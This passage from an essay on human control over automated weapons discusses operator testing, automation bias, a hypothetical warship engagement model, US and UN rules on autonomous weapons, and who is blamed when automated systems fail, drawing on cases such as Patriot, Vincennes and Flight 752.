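Inserting errors more often shortens the test but makes the crew seem better at catching them than it would be when errors are rare. Wolfe, Horowitz and Kenner (2005) had people search cluttered images for a target. They missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only one image in 100 did. Testers could run most sessions with frequent errors and a few with rare ones, then use the difference in miss rates to correct the result.

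Questionnaires about trust are a poor substitute for counting operators' decisions. Ranes, Vogl and Atchley (2026), who studied 17 military aviators in a simulator, note that it is still unclear how closely people's stated trust matches their actual use of automation. Larwood and colleagues suggest continuing to monitor operators for unusual patterns of acceptance once a system is in service. A crew that approves 300 proposals in a row may have judged each one correctly or may have stopped checking them.

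Tests should begin while designers can still change the weapon. Hawley describes American military development as an "irreversible waterfall", in which most serious evaluation happens just before a formal milestone, when the system is nearly complete. He also thinks people can rarely tell whether operators and automation will work well together until experts have tried a prototype. The Auto GCAS team could run such trials. Before the Air Force put the system into regular service, flight tests included about 1,600 automatic recoveries in 141 hours, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine.

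### A ship near a civil air route

In a hypothetical deployment, a warship expects sea-skimming missiles while airliners pass overhead and friendly jets return to a nearby carrier. Over the deployment, its software proposes firing at 40 low, fast tracks, of which 38 are missiles and two are friendly jets, and at five high tracks on the air route, of which four are airliners and one is an attacker.

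The crew has 20 seconds to judge a low track. It vetoes wrong and right shots at the same rates as the stressed reviewer, and answers too late in 10% of cases. The crew has about 11 minutes to judge an aircraft on the air route, which is enough time to call civil controllers, so it vetoes 90% of the wrong shots and 10% of the right ones. It still fails to answer in 10% of these cases because it is busy with something else.

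The captain could use one mode for the whole sky or different modes for different parts of it. The last row adds a corridor for returning jets, where the weapon needs approval to fire. Both jets use the corridor, but four of the 38 missiles also happen to fly through it.

| Arrangement | Friendly jets hit | Airliners hit | Attackers not engaged |
|---|---|---|---|
| Automatic fire at every track, no veto | 2.0 | 4.0 | 0 |
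| Veto for every track | 1.3 | 0.8 | 1.8 |
| Approval for every track | 1.1 | 0.4 | 5.7 |
| Approval on the air route, automatic fire elsewhere | 2.0 | 0.4 | 0.2 |
| Approval on the air route and in the jets' corridor, automatic fire elsewhere | 1.1 | 0.4 | 0.8 |

Dividing the sky with a corridor results in no more aircraft being hit than requiring approval everywhere, and about five fewer attackers get through, because the crew spends its time where its judgment can help. On the air route, requiring approval is also safer than allowing a veto. It halves the number of airliners hit, because the weapon doesn't fire if a distracted crew fails to respond, and it leaves only 0.1 more attackers unengaged.

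Whether to use the corridor is a closer decision, and a captain could reasonably choose either arrangement. Compared with automatic fire at all low tracks, the corridor saves 0.9 jets and leaves 0.6 more attackers unengaged. The ship's guns and decoys may still stop some of those attackers, but a missile that hits can kill dozens of sailors, while a jet carries one or two people who may be able to eject.

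The Navy manual's rule about contacts that do not reply should not apply on the air route, where it would classify an airliner with a broken transponder as hostile. If a high aircraft dives towards the ship, the aircraft may have to move from the approval rule to the automatic one, and its recorded height should trigger that change, not a spoken report. Ballistic missiles also arrive from above, but they fly several times faster than any airliner, so a speed threshold can distinguish them.

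The captain could avoid much of the trade-off by having the jets return through a corridor on the side away from the threat. All fire could then be forbidden there without weakening the ship's defense unless a missile comes that way. This depends on the jets keeping to the corridor and on the ship's crew knowing that they are still in the air. The crew of the *Gettysburg* believed that all friendly aircraft had landed, so the ban should stay in force until the carrier confirms that the last jet is on deck.

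## What the rules demand of the operator, and who is blamed

A rule on human control can require that a person be present, be able to intervene, or be likely to intervene well. An operator who intervenes badly can produce worse results than the weapon would alone, yet governments have written very little about how well operators must perform.

Some commitments require only that a human be present. Lawder and Chiacu (2026), in *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, report the US treasury secretary's account of an understanding between the American and Chinese presidents. An officer who approved every target without looking at it would arguably satisfy an agreement in those terms.

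### Directive 3000.09

The main American rule, Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, requires designers to let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It does not require anyone to approve or veto each shot. A commander who sets the area, the duration and the types of target may have exercised enough judgment before the weapon is switched on. The version annotated by CNAS covers both autonomous and semi-autonomous weapons, from design to use in combat, so it applies to Patriot in either mode.

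Senior officials must normally approve a new autonomous weapon before development and again before it enters service. The 2023 directive exempts weapons from these reviews if they defend crewed bases, ships and vehicles against sudden or mass attacks, select only equipment as targets, and are supervised by an operator. Supervision here means that the design lets operators stop an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur". The exemption is practical because armed forces have relied on such defences for decades and may need new ones quickly. But operators of these weapons have the least time to act, and the exemption requires that they be able to intervene without requiring evidence that they do it well.

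Other clauses in the directive relate more directly to the operator's performance. Displays must be easy for trained operators to understand, the armed services must train operators in what the weapon can and cannot do, and testers must use realistic conditions. A thorough tester could cite these clauses to justify inserting wrong machine decisions into a test and counting how many the crew catches. But the directive does not require that count or set a minimum score.

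In June 2026, the White House's *National Security Presidential Memorandum 11* gave the defence secretary 90 days to update the directive and ordered annual reviews after that, because AI capabilities change so quickly. The government had not published a new version by late September, according to *美俄被曝在联合国管控AI武器谈判中弱化安全条款* (谭, 2026), a report for the Chinese news agency Xinhua. In a letter about the revision, Senator Ruben Gallego (2026) asked how the defence department was balancing rapid adoption against the danger that enemies would manipulate weapons into causing friendly fire. The new version could address this danger by requiring tests of whether crews can catch such manipulation.

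### The Political Declaration

The US State Department launched the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in 2023, and more than 50 states had endorsed it by the end of 2024. It is not legally binding. The endorsing states agree that people who use or approve military AI should have training to help them make sound judgments and reduce the risk of automation bias. They also agree to have safeguards against failures, such as the ability to switch off a system that behaves unexpectedly.

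The declaration therefore addresses the quality of operators' decisions more directly than the American directive does. But a state can keep its promise to train operators against automation bias by running a course, whether or not the course works. The declaration also has no commitment on algorithm aversion, which such training can make worse.

### The UN expert group's text

Governments have discussed autonomous weapons for more than ten years under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty that restricts arms such as landmines and blinding lasers. The December 2025 draft by the treaty's group of governmental experts, *Rolling text* (GGE on LAWS, 2025), calls for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Under the draft, states should limit a weapon's target types, area, duration and number of engagements. They should also ensure that a weapon can be switched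 off in time "and/or" that it can destroy or disable itself, so the draft does not firmly require that a person be able to intervene.

The draft's clause on operators' errors reads in full: "Implement measures to prevent and mitigate, as much as possible, automation bias." A separate clause recommends testing with realistic simulations, but the draft doesn't connect the two. A state could test the weapon in a simulator, give its crews written guidance on automation bias and never find out how often they accept a wrong target. The draft says only that states "should" do these things. Stop Killer Robots' *Box IV* (2026), a statement from a campaign coalition, urged delegates to turn the whole section into legal requirements.

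| Text | Legal force | Must a person be present during the attack? | Must a person be able to intervene? | What it requires or recommends about intervening well | Must anyone measure that? |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Directive 3000.09 (2023) | Binds the US military | No | Yes, for the exempted defensive weapons | Training, clear displays, realistic tests | No |
| Political Declaration | None | No | Recommended as one possible safeguard | Training against automation bias | No |
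| UN draft, December 2025 | None | No | Not if the weapon can disable itself | Measures against automation bias, training, realistic tests | No |

The expert group adopted its final report by consensus on 4 September 2026. According to EJIL: Talk!'s *Characterizing Lethal Autonomous Weapon Systems* (2026), the report covers any combination of weapons and technology "capable of identifying, selecting, and engaging a target" with loss of life and without intervention by its operator. In a United Nations transcript, the chair explains that what matters is what a weapon can do, not what it was designed to do. By that test, a Patriot battery in semi-automatic mode would probably still count, because changing one setting lets it fire by itself.

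EJIL: Talk! warns that the wording is broad enough to include sensors and software that only feed data to a weapon, which might then need separate legal reviews. These reviews could burden armies with large networks, but they could also be useful, since the *Gettysburg*'s crew lacked decisive information partly because of faults in its IFF equipment and data link.

American and Russian diplomats got several safeguards deleted on the last day of talks, according to a Washington Post investigation summarised in IANS's *US, Russia weaken UN killer-AI safeguards* (2026). One was a requirement that people review targets selected by AI. 谭's incomplete list of the others includes requirements that weapons work predictably and reliably, but not automation bias. Before the group adopted the report, Türkiye stated for the record that it did not read the references to human judgment and control as requiring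 constant direct control.

The usefulness of the deleted review clause would have depended on the target. For a planned strike on a building, it could have given reviewers a reason to insist on enough time. For incoming missiles, it would have required approval for every shot, and missiles would have gotten through when the crew ran out of time.

Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires people who plan or decide on an attack to do everything feasible to verify that the target is a military one. The Lieber Institute's *Target Selection by Machines* stresses that this duty applies to the specific object. Knowing that mobile rocket launchers are lawful targets does not establish that a sensor has found a launcher "rather than an ice-cream van".

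An operator can feasibly do little in 20 seconds, so the duty requires little of them at that point. It arguably requires more of the people who had hours beforehand to repair the IFF equipment or pass on the flight schedule.

### The November 2026 review conference

The CCW's 128 member states met in Geneva in November 2026 to decide what to do with the experts' work, but did not agree to negotiate a binding treaty. JURIST's *UN arms conference falls short of treaty mandate on autonomous weapons* (2026) reports that they gave the expert group two more years, 2027 and 2028, to "elaborate" an instrument. They will decide afterwards whether it should be binding.

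*Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (Løvold, 2026) describes how the proposal was weakened. Early in the week, a clear majority backed negotiating a binding protocol by 2028. At about 2 a.m. on the final Saturday, the text still proposed to "negotiate" an instrument that included prohibitions and restrictions. Russia reportedly objected to both phrases, and by 3:30 both were gone. Løvold favours a treaty and thinks states should now pursue one outside the CCW.

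Switzerland, whose ambassador presided, called the result a "significant step forward", while the International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC) regretted it. One campaign counted 98 states in favour of a binding instrument or open to negotiating one, but the CCW works by consensus, so a single state can block it. Until at least 2028, any requirement to measure how well operators intervene will therefore most likely have to come from national policy or a treaty negotiated outside the CCW.

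### "Meaningful human control"

The ICRC and many campaigners want binding rules to guarantee "meaningful human control", a phrase the British group Article 36 introduced in 2013. "Meaningful" is meant to exclude token control, such as pressing a button whenever a light comes on. A person with meaningful control has enough information, time and authority to change the outcome.

ICRC's *Expert Meeting* (2021) notes broad agreement that humans must retain "meaningful", "appropriate" or "effective" control, but less clarity about what type and degree of control is required.

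Bode and Watts argue that air defence has meanwhile been setting a bad standard for human control. In their view, international norms grow out of what armed forces do as well as what diplomats write. Militaries have continued to speak of human control even as air defence operators became supervisors. If diplomats treat these weapons as old and uncontroversial, they accept that standard without debating it. "Human control" can then describe an operator who has a few seconds, a label computed by software and no independent way to check it.

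The history of Patriot only partly fits this account. After the 2003 shootdowns, the Air Force was given authority over every shot and the Weapon Safe setting was introduced, which shows that practice can tighten human control as well as loosen it. Bode and Watts also rely heavily on accidents, which can't be used to calculate a success rate.

Their criticism of the wording is harder to answer. A crew that agrees with everything on the screen can't clearly fail a standard of "meaningful" or "appropriate" control, because no one has defined failure. A regulator could define it, for example by ruling that a crew does not control the weapon in any sense relevant to safety if it stops none of 50 wrong engagements inserted into a realistic exercise.

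CNA (2018), an American research organisation, similarly warned against putting rules above outcomes. It also listed air defence among the settings where civilians are rare or easy to identify. The shootdowns of Iran Air Flight 655 and Ukraine International Airlines Flight 752 are strong evidence against relying on that assumption.

### The moral crumple zone

In *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019), the anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish describes how the nearest operator can be blamed when an automated system fails, despite having had only limited control over what it did. A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. The operator similarly absorbs the blame, which protects the technology and the organisation behind it.

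A self-driving test car run by Uber killed a pedestrian in Arizona in 2018. The safety driver had been looking at a phone. Uber had disabled the car maker's emergency braking whenever Uber's software was driving, and it had stopped putting a second employee in each car, which left one person alone with a long monitoring task. Prosecutors declined to charge the company but charged the driver, who pleaded guilty to endangerment in 2023. The driver was at fault, which shows that a person in a moral crumple zone need not be innocent.

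If the idea is right, operators will be blamed out of proportion to their control. Testing it on a weapon means finding out both what the operator could have done and whom the investigators criticised.

### The reprimand recommended for the Patriot director

One such test is the reprimand that an Army board recommended for the Patriot tactical director after the loss of the US Navy F/A-18 in April 2003.

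According to Hawley, the director had some control. The director could have prevented the shot by leaving the launchers on standby, and the job included knowing which mode the batteries were in. But other people had chosen automatic mode, improvised the standby arrangement and trained the crews badly, and interference had created the false track.

The board faulted the director for not aborting the missile in flight, which was probably the hardest thing to get right. The recommendation therefore fits Elish's idea well if Hawley is right about what happened. It fits less well if, as Central Command says, the command centre itself ordered the launch.

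The outcomes of both cases fit the idea poorly. Central Command saw no grounds for disciplinary action. The director came close to taking the blame, but the Army's own board of inquiry criticised the training of Patriot crews in general.

Other shootdowns ended differently. The US Navy punished nobody for Flight 655, and the captain of the *Vincennes* later received a medal for his period in command. In 2023, an Iranian court sentenced the commander of the launcher that destroyed Flight 752 to 13 years in prison and nine other people to between one and three years. Victims' families rejected the trial, saying it spared senior officials. According to Iran, the crew had misaligned the launcher and fired without approval. If so, its commander had more control than the Patriot director did, but had not decided to leave the airspace open to airliners. These cases are too few and too different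 to show that blame usually falls on the operator.

### The case for naming a responsible person

Many people want an identifiable person behind every attack because they expect that person to be careful. An officer who must answer for a wrong engagement has a reason to check beforehand whether the IFF equipment works and when friendly jets are due back. A prosecutor also needs someone whose decisions a court can examine. Stop Killer Robots' *Statement on Box V* (2026) argues that meaningful accountability requires meaningful human control over the weapon.

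The December draft from the GGE on LAWS expert group states that nobody can transfer responsibility to a machine. It also recommends understandable displays, clear instructions and training for the people who remain responsible. But Castellanos-Jankiewicz points out that the report adopted in September assigns no responsibility to the companies that build the weapons. Leaving them out could increase the share of blame that falls on soldiers.

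Fear of blame can make operators more careful, but it also changes their decision threshold. A reviewer who expects ten times as much blame for a wrong engagement as for a missed threat may act as though the wrong engagement were ten times as bad. If the two errors are in fact equally serious, that reviewer will block far too many correct engagements.

Blame can also push towards firing. The captain and tactical action officer of the *Stark* received reprimands after the 1987 attack, and other captains knew this when the *Vincennes* fired a year later. New rules and warnings of an attack also influenced that decision, so nobody can say how much the reprimands mattered.

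Prosecution is harder than the argument implies, because international criminal law generally requires intent. Castellanos-Jankiewicz describes how a Russian drone killed the three civilians in Zaporizhzhia in July 2026. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a gas station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people who were sheltering. The drone had no link to its operators at the time, and they had selected a category of target rather than a victim.

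Giving a person 20 seconds to approve the final dive would not necessarily have solved this problem, because an honest mistake made under pressure is also hard to prosecute as a war crime. Prosecutors could do more with the earlier decision to attack a gas station using experimental software that would be out of contact. A court could consider whether that decision was lawful without proof that anyone intended the three deaths. Some lawyers already hold that the people who deploy such a weapon are responsible for its effects and for taking proper precautions.

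The best person to hold responsible is therefore usually the commander who chose the mode, the area and the targets, and who had time to think and ask questions. This is compatible with the June memorandum, which places accountability for AI within the military chain of command, according to Nguyen and Horowitz in *What Trump's National Security AI Memo Gets Right and Leaves Unresolved*. Victims' families can be compensated even if no individual is held responsible. In 1996, the United States agreed to pay $61.8 million to the families of those killed on Flight 655 without holding any of the ship's crew liable.

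Operators sometimes deserve blame, such as when they ignore a clear warning or fire without permission. Simulator tests would help distinguish carelessness from an impossible task. If well-trained crews miss 60% of a certain kind of software error in the simulator, one more miss is poor evidence that an operator was negligent, but it would be much better evidence if those crews missed only 2%.
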